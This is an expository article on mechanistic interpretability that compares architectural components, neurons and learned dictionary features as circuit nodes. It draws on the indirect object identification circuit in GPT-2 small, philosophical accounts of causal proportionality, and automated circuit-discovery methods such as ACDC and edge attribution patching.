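# Architectural Components and Learned Features as the Nodes of Circuit Explanations

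## What a circuit is and what its nodes can be

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that researchers think produces one of the network's behaviours. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the numbers inside a trained network to work out the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the field's name, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. Those posts were about image classifiers, but most of the work since then has been about language models.

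A circuit is a graph whose nodes are internal parts of the network and whose edges are the influences of one node on another. In a much-reused example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues named this task indirect object identification and traced it to 26 attention heads, parts of the model that move information from one word to another. They noted that their nodes were coarser than those in Olah's posts, where a node was a meaningful direction in the network's internal activity. So researchers have disagreed about what a node should be for about as long as they have drawn circuits, partly over how much of the model's computation one node should cover.

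### The transformer as a running sum

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

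Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of viewing this design that most circuit research has adopted. They treat the vector at each position as a residual stream, a running sum that every block reads from and adds its output to. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

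$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Blocks only add to the stream, so what layer 2 writes there remains available to layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. An edge can therefore join two nodes in distant layers. The stream also has no preferred axes, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This makes the 768 individual numbers poor candidates for nodes, although directions in the stream may be good ones.

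An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, and each works in a space of only 64 dimensions. A head's computation divides into two parts:

- The query-key part (QK) determines where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot products of query and keys, rescaled to sum to 1, give the weight that each position receives.
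- The output-value part (OV) determines what the head copies. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the QK weights, and maps the result back into the stream.

In the name mover heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit, the QK part puts most of its attention on "Mary", and the OV part raises the logit of whichever name receives the attention. Wang and colleagues tested the OV part alone by simulating perfect attention to a name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

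An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's width. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, measured after the nonlinearity. There are usually four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Rotating the list would change the computation because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. The architecture therefore singles out the neurons, but no particular axes of the stream.

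### Superposition

Choosing nodes is difficult partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated roles in different contexts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation: a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this is French" or "this is a surname") than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly perpendicular. The paper calls this superposition.

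*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions.

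A network can store features in overlapping directions as long as those features are rarely active together. For example, five features could have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and negative along the other two. A nonlinearity that discards small and negative values then recovers the right feature. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the reading is only about 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the direction between them, so the network recovers an inactive feature instead of the two active ones.

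A network that packs features in this way will contain neurons that respond to several of them, and the same reasoning applies to the residual stream and to the space inside an attention head. The demonstration used toy networks, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered it very unclear how much would generalise to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that superposition arises because ordinary architectures permit it, not because deep networks require it, and that some researchers now design models that discourage it.

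### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a node matters by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. One way to do this is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one node's activation with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the node carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the swap for every node gives a map of the relevant ones. Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts, so this experiment would miss a node that represents "the answer is a place".

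Ablation replaces a node's activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, since later parts of the model may depend on the node's typical value as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice.

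The direction of a patch can change the result. Suppose that node C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Putting a corrupted activation into A during a normal run breaks the behaviour, which shows that A matters. Putting a correct activation into A during a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong. If either A or B would suffice, corrupting A alone does no damage, while restoring A alone repairs the output. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the difference between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive did the same job.

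Each exact patch requires a separate run of the model, which is manageable for a hundred nodes but very slow for a million. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every node with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each node's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found these estimates accurate in a small model except in the earliest parts of the network, where they were too low. Circuits with very fine-grained nodes generally rely on approximations of this type.

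### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of influential nodes still needs a test as a whole. Let $m$ be a measure of how well the model does the task, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the whole model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every node ablated. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, define

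$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves by itself. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, so lower is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the fully ablated model has one of 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit still gives 1.2, completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2, so something outside the circuit is contributing to the logit difference.

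Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of faithfulness. Their whole model scored 3.56 and their circuit came within 0.46 of that, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. The two conventions agree only if the fully ablated model scores zero, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that reduce its score. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit without them could outscore the model.

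Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of completeness than the formula above. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, either of which suffices for the task. A researcher who found only one would have a perfectly faithful circuit but miss half the explanation. They therefore required that removing any subset of the circuit's nodes should affect the circuit and the whole model about equally. There were too many subsets to check them all, so they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, which revealed no serious gap. But a search for the worst case found subsets where the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, out of the original 3.56, so the circuit is faithful but not complete.

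### The kinds of node

Architectural components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, are parts built into a model by design. A circuit whose nodes are architectural components is a component-level circuit.

A head subspace is a set of directions within what one head reads or writes. Using subspaces as nodes allows a single head to appear in a circuit more than once, for instance with one node for the identity of a repeated name and another for its position.

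Neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, can also serve as nodes. They divide an MLP layer into thousands of parts without further training.

A learned feature is a direction that researchers find by training a sparse dictionary on the model's activations. The dictionary can be a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs an activation from a few active features, or a transcoder, which approximates an MLP layer's mapping from input to output. Anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct enters the circuit as an error node. Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained.

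A weight component is a simple piece of a weight matrix, usually of rank one, so it reads along one direction and writes along another. Researchers learn the pieces so that only a few are needed on any one input.

These choices lead to very different numbers of nodes in the same model.

| Kind of node | Number in GPT-2 small | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 144 + 12 = 156 | The architecture |
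| Head subspaces | No fixed number; each head has 64 dimensions to divide | The researcher |
| Neurons | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | The architecture |
| Learned features | 221,184 with 8 features per stream dimension; 1,769,472 with 64 | The researcher |
| Weight components | 72 × 6,144 = 442,368 in one decomposition | The researcher |

The table's figures for learned features come from applying the ratios used in two studies of other models to all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per dimension in Pythia-70M, and Arora and colleagues used 8 per dimension in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Both placed dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

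The count of weight components comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which decomposed the model's 72 attention and MLP weight matrices together. A separate study of one of those matrices in the same paper used 24,576 components instead of 6,144. The number of components in use also depends on training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) allowed 38,912 components for the 24 matrices of a four-layer model, and only about 10,000 were still active at the end.

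The gap between coarse and fine nodes is even wider in more recent models. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Many researchers also count a unit as a separate node at each token position, which multiplies these counts by the number of tokens in the prompt.

### Fineness and origin

Nodes differ in fineness, which is how much of the computation one node covers, and in origin, which is whether the node is native to the model or exists only because someone trained an additional tool on top of it. People often conflate these properties when debating nodes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), lists them separately.

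Whether a node is coarse or fine is separate from whether it is architectural or learned. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the most familiar comparison is between attention heads, which are coarse and architectural, and SAE features, which are fine and learned. Neurons, however, are fine and architectural. Researchers also often merge learned features that appear to play one role into a single node, called a supernode, which is coarse but still depends on a trained dictionary.

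The distinction between a node's granularity and its origin affects what an experiment can establish. If a circuit of SAE features beats a circuit of heads on some test, the reason may be that the features are finer-grained or that they were learned by training an SAE. Li and Subramani compare heads with neurons, which differ in granularity but are both architectural components. Arora and colleagues compare neurons with SAE features on the same task, which comes closer to isolating the effect of that training, although the number of nodes still differs.

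Whether a node is architectural or learned is also a matter of degree. A head subspace lies inside an architectural component, but someone has to choose its directions. Weight components are parts of the model's own matrices, but a training procedure determines how those matrices are divided. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of such a decomposition, so its features can count as parts of the activations or of the weights, depending on how one writes the equations.

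## How to tell that a node is too coarse or too fine

A network's weights are enough to write the whole model as one enormous mathematical function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that this description would be useless on its own for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. A graph with a single node for the whole model would be no more useful. Useful nodes lie in between, and philosophers of science have a standard for finding the right level. Under this standard, as in ablation and patching, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y.

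### Proportionality

The usual example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at any shade of red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo preferred to say that the target's redness caused the peck. Citing scarlet is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other red too. In his terms, a cause is proportional to its effect when it is just enough for the effect.

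*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) treats proportionality as a virtue that explanations have to different degrees, not as a condition for their truth. The claim that scarlet causes pecking is true, because showing the pigeon a scarlet target produces a peck and showing it a blue one does not, but the claim omits the other reds that also produce pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) contrasts this with the claim that the pigeon pecked because the target had some colour or other, which is false because the pigeon ignores most colours. Other things being equal, Woodward prefers whichever true causal claim about an effect more fully shows what the effect depends on.

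A claim can fail this rule even if it covers every case the experimenter tried. If the experimenter has only scarlet and cyan targets, "scarlet gets a peck and cyan does not" fully describes the results but gives no information about maroon or green. Patching between one pair of prompts has the same weakness.

Woodward thinks that a list of every shade in the spectrum, recording whether the pigeon pecks at each, captures the dependence just as well as "red" does. The list is less economical because it makes unnecessary distinctions, but it misrepresents nothing. So a node that is too coarse hides something that the effect depends on, whereas one that is too fine makes the graph harder to read by adding distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

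### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward makes the idea of needless detail precise. Let E be the effect, X a coarse variable and Y a finer one. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things hold:

- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
- Once X is fixed, no change to Y that is compatible with X's value changes E.

For the pigeon, X is whether the target is red and Y is its exact shade. Changing the shade from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but it also changes whether the target is red. Changing it from scarlet to maroon keeps the target red, and the pigeon still pecks. The last condition covers every change of shade that keeps the target red, so finding a few shades that all produce a peck does not establish it.

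Complete irrelevance is an ideal case, and Woodward also accepts explanations that leave out almost irrelevant detail. His example is a gas, whose large-scale behaviour depends on quantities such as temperature. Given those quantities, almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to the same behaviour.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria of this kind recommend explanations that are either too low-level, because these represent more of what the effect depends on, or so high-level that they are almost empty. Woodward replies to the first charge that when low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, it adds nothing to the explanation of that effect. He claims only that the coarse explanation is then no worse than the fine one. In most sciences this settles the choice, because nobody can produce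 the fine explanation, such as an account of the stock market in terms of particle physics.

That practical argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can compute every activation and draw graphs with thousands of nodes. The case for coarse nodes then depends more on the effort they save in giving and following an explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) presents a formal model in which a speaker weighs an explanation's usefulness to the listener against the effort of producing and processing it.

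To illustrate the second charge, Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The merged cause "red target or tickling or stimulation" covers more cases than "red target", but it is hardly informative. Woodward would keep the three as separate variables because an experimenter can set each one independently. A blindfold would stop the red target from working but leave tickling unaffected, and the merged variable cannot represent that difference. For the same reason, two nodes with equal effects may need to stay separate if they act through different parts of the network.

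### A toy example

Suppose that an attention head writes the vector

$$h = a\,u + b\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the prompt. Later layers read $u$ for one task and $v$ for another, so the score on task 1 is $2a$ and the score on task 2 is $3b$. On task 1 prompts, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, which gives a score of 4. On task 2 prompts, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives a score of 3. Here ablation means setting the node to zero.

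| What the experimenter ablates | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole head | 4 | 3 |
| Only the $u$ direction | 4 | 0 |
| Only the $v$ direction | 0 | 3 |

A circuit with the head as one node correctly shows that both tasks depend on the head. It omits that they depend on different directions and that an experimenter could therefore destroy task 1 without harming task 2. The circuit loses this information because it treats the head as a single unit that is either intact or ablated, even though $a$ and $b$ can both be recovered from the vector $h$. The head is thus too coarse a node for explaining both tasks. Researchers have also reported heads with several roles in real models.

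Next, suppose that a dictionary splits $a$ into three features whose activations add up to it, $a = f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, and that later layers read each feature with weight 2. The score on task 1 is

$$2f_1 + 2f_2 + 2f_3 = 2a$$

Activations of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give a score of 4, as do any other three numbers that add up to 2. Once $a$ is known, the individual features are irrelevant to the score, so splitting the node into them adds nothing to the explanation.

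Ablating the features one at a time would not reveal whether the split is idle. Starting from (0, 1, 1), removing either the second or the third feature lowers the score from 4 to 2, so both look important. But each ablation also lowers $a$ from 2 to 1, and that change accounts for the drop. To find out, an experimenter has to change the features while keeping their sum fixed, for example by replacing (2, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 1).

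The result changes if later layers read the third feature with weight −1:

$$2f_1 + 2f_2 - f_3$$

Now (2, 0, 0) still gives 4, but (0, 1, 1) gives 1. Since $a$ is 2 in both cases, a circuit that grouped the three features into one node would miss this difference. The difference could arise only if the third feature wrote something besides $u$, because layers that read only $u$ respond the same way whichever feature contributed to it. For instance, the feature might also write along another direction that later layers read with weight −3, for a total weight of 2 − 3 = −1.

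Some of the split remains idle even here. The first two features have the same weight, so they can form one node and the third can form another. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both give 1. *Autonomy generalised*, a paper that builds on Woodward's account, calls this partial autonomy, in which some lower-level details matter and others do not. The right grain can therefore differ from one part of a circuit to another, and a supernode is safe only if the differences among its features are idle.

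### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and the theory states the same idea for neural networks. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ a simpler causal model of it. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the simpler model, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The simpler model is an exact description if
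$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$
for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simpler model. In the version closest to grouping nodes, each variable of $\mathcal{H}$ stands for its own group of network variables, and the remaining network variables are dropped. The equation fails if two network states count as the same state of a group but lead to different outputs, as in the toy example with weight −1, where $a = 2$ goes with scores of both 4 and 1. Directions such as $u$ and $v$ usually extend across many neurons, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows a change of axes before the grouping. It describes a network that had learned to judge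 whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both matching or both differing). Researchers found no direct grouping of its neurons that worked, but a grouping worked after they rotated the axes.

### What the test leaves open

The investigator still has to choose which effect to explain. Ablating the whole head and ablating only the $u$ direction both lower performance on task 1 by 4, so dividing the head explains nothing further if task 1 is the only effect of interest. The head is too coarse only when task 2 is also of interest. Woodward accepts that the choice of effect reflects the investigator's interests, and he thinks no theory of explanation can avoid this.

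Whether a split is needed also depends on how the effect is measured. With a weight of −1 on the third feature, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) give scores of 4 and 1. If the model answers correctly whenever the score is above zero, it is right in both cases. The split is then unnecessary for explaining whether the answer is correct, but it matters for explaining the score. The effect may also include how the model responds to ablation. Suppose that all three weights are 2 again, but one later head reads the first feature and another reads the other two. Both cases score 4 in the intact model, but ablating the first head leaves scores of 0 and 4.

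The choice of prompts can matter just as much. If the third feature is inactive on every prompt in the experiment, its weight of −1 has no effect, and the split appears to make no difference. Prompts that activate the feature could change that conclusion.

The choice is harder when two features are always active together. Suppose that on real text the second and third features always have the same activation $g$, with weights 2 and −1. Together they contribute $2g - g = g$, so a single node predicts every score the model produces there. Setting only the third feature to zero raises the score at (0, 1, 1) from 1 to 2, but it puts the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Grouping the two features is therefore harmless for predicting what the model does on real text, but it would mislead someone who wanted to edit one of them.

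Interchange interventions, the form of patching that causal abstraction relies on, only partly avoid this problem. Each patched value comes from a real input, but its combination with the unpatched values can still be artificial. Copying the third feature alone from a prompt where it is inactive produces the same unnatural state as setting it to zero.

Exact irrelevance is too strict for real networks, so researchers have to decide how much error to tolerate. If later layers read the third feature with weight 1.9 instead of −1, (2, 0, 0) gives 4 and (0, 1, 1) gives 3.9. Grouping the features would then introduce an error of 2.5%, which most researchers would probably accept. Woodward grants that this decision involves weighing benefits against drawbacks, but points out that the size of the omitted factor is still a fact about the world. In causal abstraction, a common measure is interchange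 intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, but researchers still have to decide what score is high enough.

According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), circuit methods commonly keep a component only if its effect exceeds some arbitrary threshold. Such a threshold can bias comparisons between coarse and fine nodes, because splitting a node divides its effect among the pieces. In the version of the toy example where every weight is 2, ablating $a$ at (0, 1, 1) has an effect of 4, and ablating either active feature has an effect of 2. A threshold of 3 would keep $a$ and discard both features, although together they carry the same information as $a$.

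## The case for attention heads and MLP layers

Most circuit studies of language models have used attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, even though nodes that large can hide important distinctions. One reason is that these components are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary to get them, and two groups studying the same model start from the same list of nodes.

The outputs of these nodes also add up exactly to the residual stream, so a graph of all of them leaves nothing out and needs no error nodes. (The model does rescale the final sum before computing the logits, so contributions to a logit are only approximately additive.)

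Exact sums allow exact experiments. Each node reads the sum of the earlier outputs, so an experimenter can change what one node receives from another and leave everything else alone. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on a corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge from $u$ to $v$ and 0 if it does not. Keeping every edge reproduces the model's normal run, and keeping none reproduces the corrupted run.

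Heads and MLP layers are also few enough to search. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. Testing each edge separately is slow but possible, and Hanna and colleagues did it for six tasks to see how well faster approximations worked.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known component-level circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows three steps:

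1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching of an early head changes everything downstream of it, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, such as the logits or another head's query:

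1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, saving all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its saved value, except the sender, which takes its value from the other version. Recompute the MLP layers and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

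With the logits as receiver, this picked out three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which favour the right name (head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). The values that the S-inhibition heads read came from two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To do this, it needs previous token heads to mark each token with the one before it.

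| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
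| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy a name if the name movers fail |

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Patching in an inverted position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting the name signal lowered it only to 1.77.

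Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training. They suspected that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. They kept the eight backup heads whose effect after the ablation exceeded an arbitrary 2% threshold, and only four of these closely resemble name movers.

The circuit's faithfulness of 87% is weaker evidence for including all 26 heads than it seems. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. The larger circuit did better on completeness. Ablating random sets or whole classes of heads exposed gaps only in the simpler circuit, although the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both.

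Wang and colleagues also tested minimality, which requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads such that ablating the head after the set still changes the score. Every head passed, though some did so narrowly. With the name movers and negative heads already ablated, ablating backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original score.

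A better test of the explanation is whether it predicts a new failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to prefer the wrong name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which it did so from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" a third time instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

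All 26 nodes in the circuit are heads, and every MLP layer keeps running as normal, so the circuit does not cover the whole computation. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, with a logit difference of −1.1. Later researchers have re-examined the task with finer nodes.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this stage with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts and the kind of node. ACDC then does the following:

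1. Start with the complete graph, at the node nearest the output.
2. Temporarily remove one incoming edge by replacing what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, discard the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
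4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node until none remain.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested the ACDC algorithm on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks, and its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts.

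ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by applying attribution patching to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ on a loss $L$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. All edges into $v$ share this gradient, so one backward pass is enough to score every edge, and the circuit consists of the highest-scoring ones. On two of three tasks, EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did. But in a small model where Syed and colleagues compared its scores with exact patching, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$).

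One cause of error is a zero gradient at the normal activation. Suppose the model's score is $\min(z, 1)$, and corrupting the prompt changes $z$ from 3 to 0. The score falls from 1 to 0, but its gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. With five points, at $z$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. The estimated effect is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6, which is closer to the true value of −1.

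Hanna and colleagues compared the methods by faithfulness instead of by resemblance to hand-made circuits. In a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP chose many heads with no connection back to the input. EAP-IG avoided this failure. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The approximations lose some faithfulness even with coarse nodes, but researchers can measure that loss by comparing them with exact patching.

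*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so a method's score does not depend on one arbitrary threshold. One measure rewards circuits that perform the task well. Another penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, including when a circuit outscores the model by omitting heads such as the negative name movers.

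Attribution methods and mask optimisation performed best on this benchmark. Mask optimisation learns which parts to keep by balancing task performance against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the same benchmark. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the approximation used in attribution patching.

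Even so, a fixed list of nodes does not guarantee that researchers will find the same circuit. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, on average, both methods chose only 23% of the nodes that either one chose.

### Reuse across tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for components that GPT-2 medium uses in more than one circuit. They first found an IOI circuit similar to Wang and colleagues', then studied a task called Colored Objects. In this task, the model might be given a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and have to name the colour of the pencil.

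The most important 2% of heads for each task came to 32 heads in total, and the two tasks shared 25 of them (78%). In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to mark the name to avoid, while the Colored Objects circuit uses "content gatherer" heads to mark the object in question. Merullo and colleagues interpret the two circuits as one general algorithm for choosing among options in the prompt.

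Merullo and colleagues supported this reading with an intervention. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads, which they had not altered, then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is more telling than the gain in accuracy, which is unsurprising because the altered heads suppress whatever they attend to and the researchers had directed them to the wrong answers.

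Shared heads might instead be heads that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues tested this objection on two more tasks. The circuit for predicting a later year shared only 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects and 3 with IOI, and the circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 with both. But at least half of the components in each new circuit are MLP layers, which could not overlap because the searches on IOI and Colored Objects had patched only heads. Counting only heads, the later-year circuit shares 4 of its 9 with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 7 with both original tasks. These overlaps are smaller than the 78% between IOI and Colored Objects, but too large to rule out the objection.

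Sharing nodes does not prove that two circuits share a mechanism either, because the same heads can connect in different ways. Across the tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, every pair of circuits had a node overlap of at least 0.25, but edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58, but the capitals circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task, compared with 0.61 for the category circuit on the capitals task.

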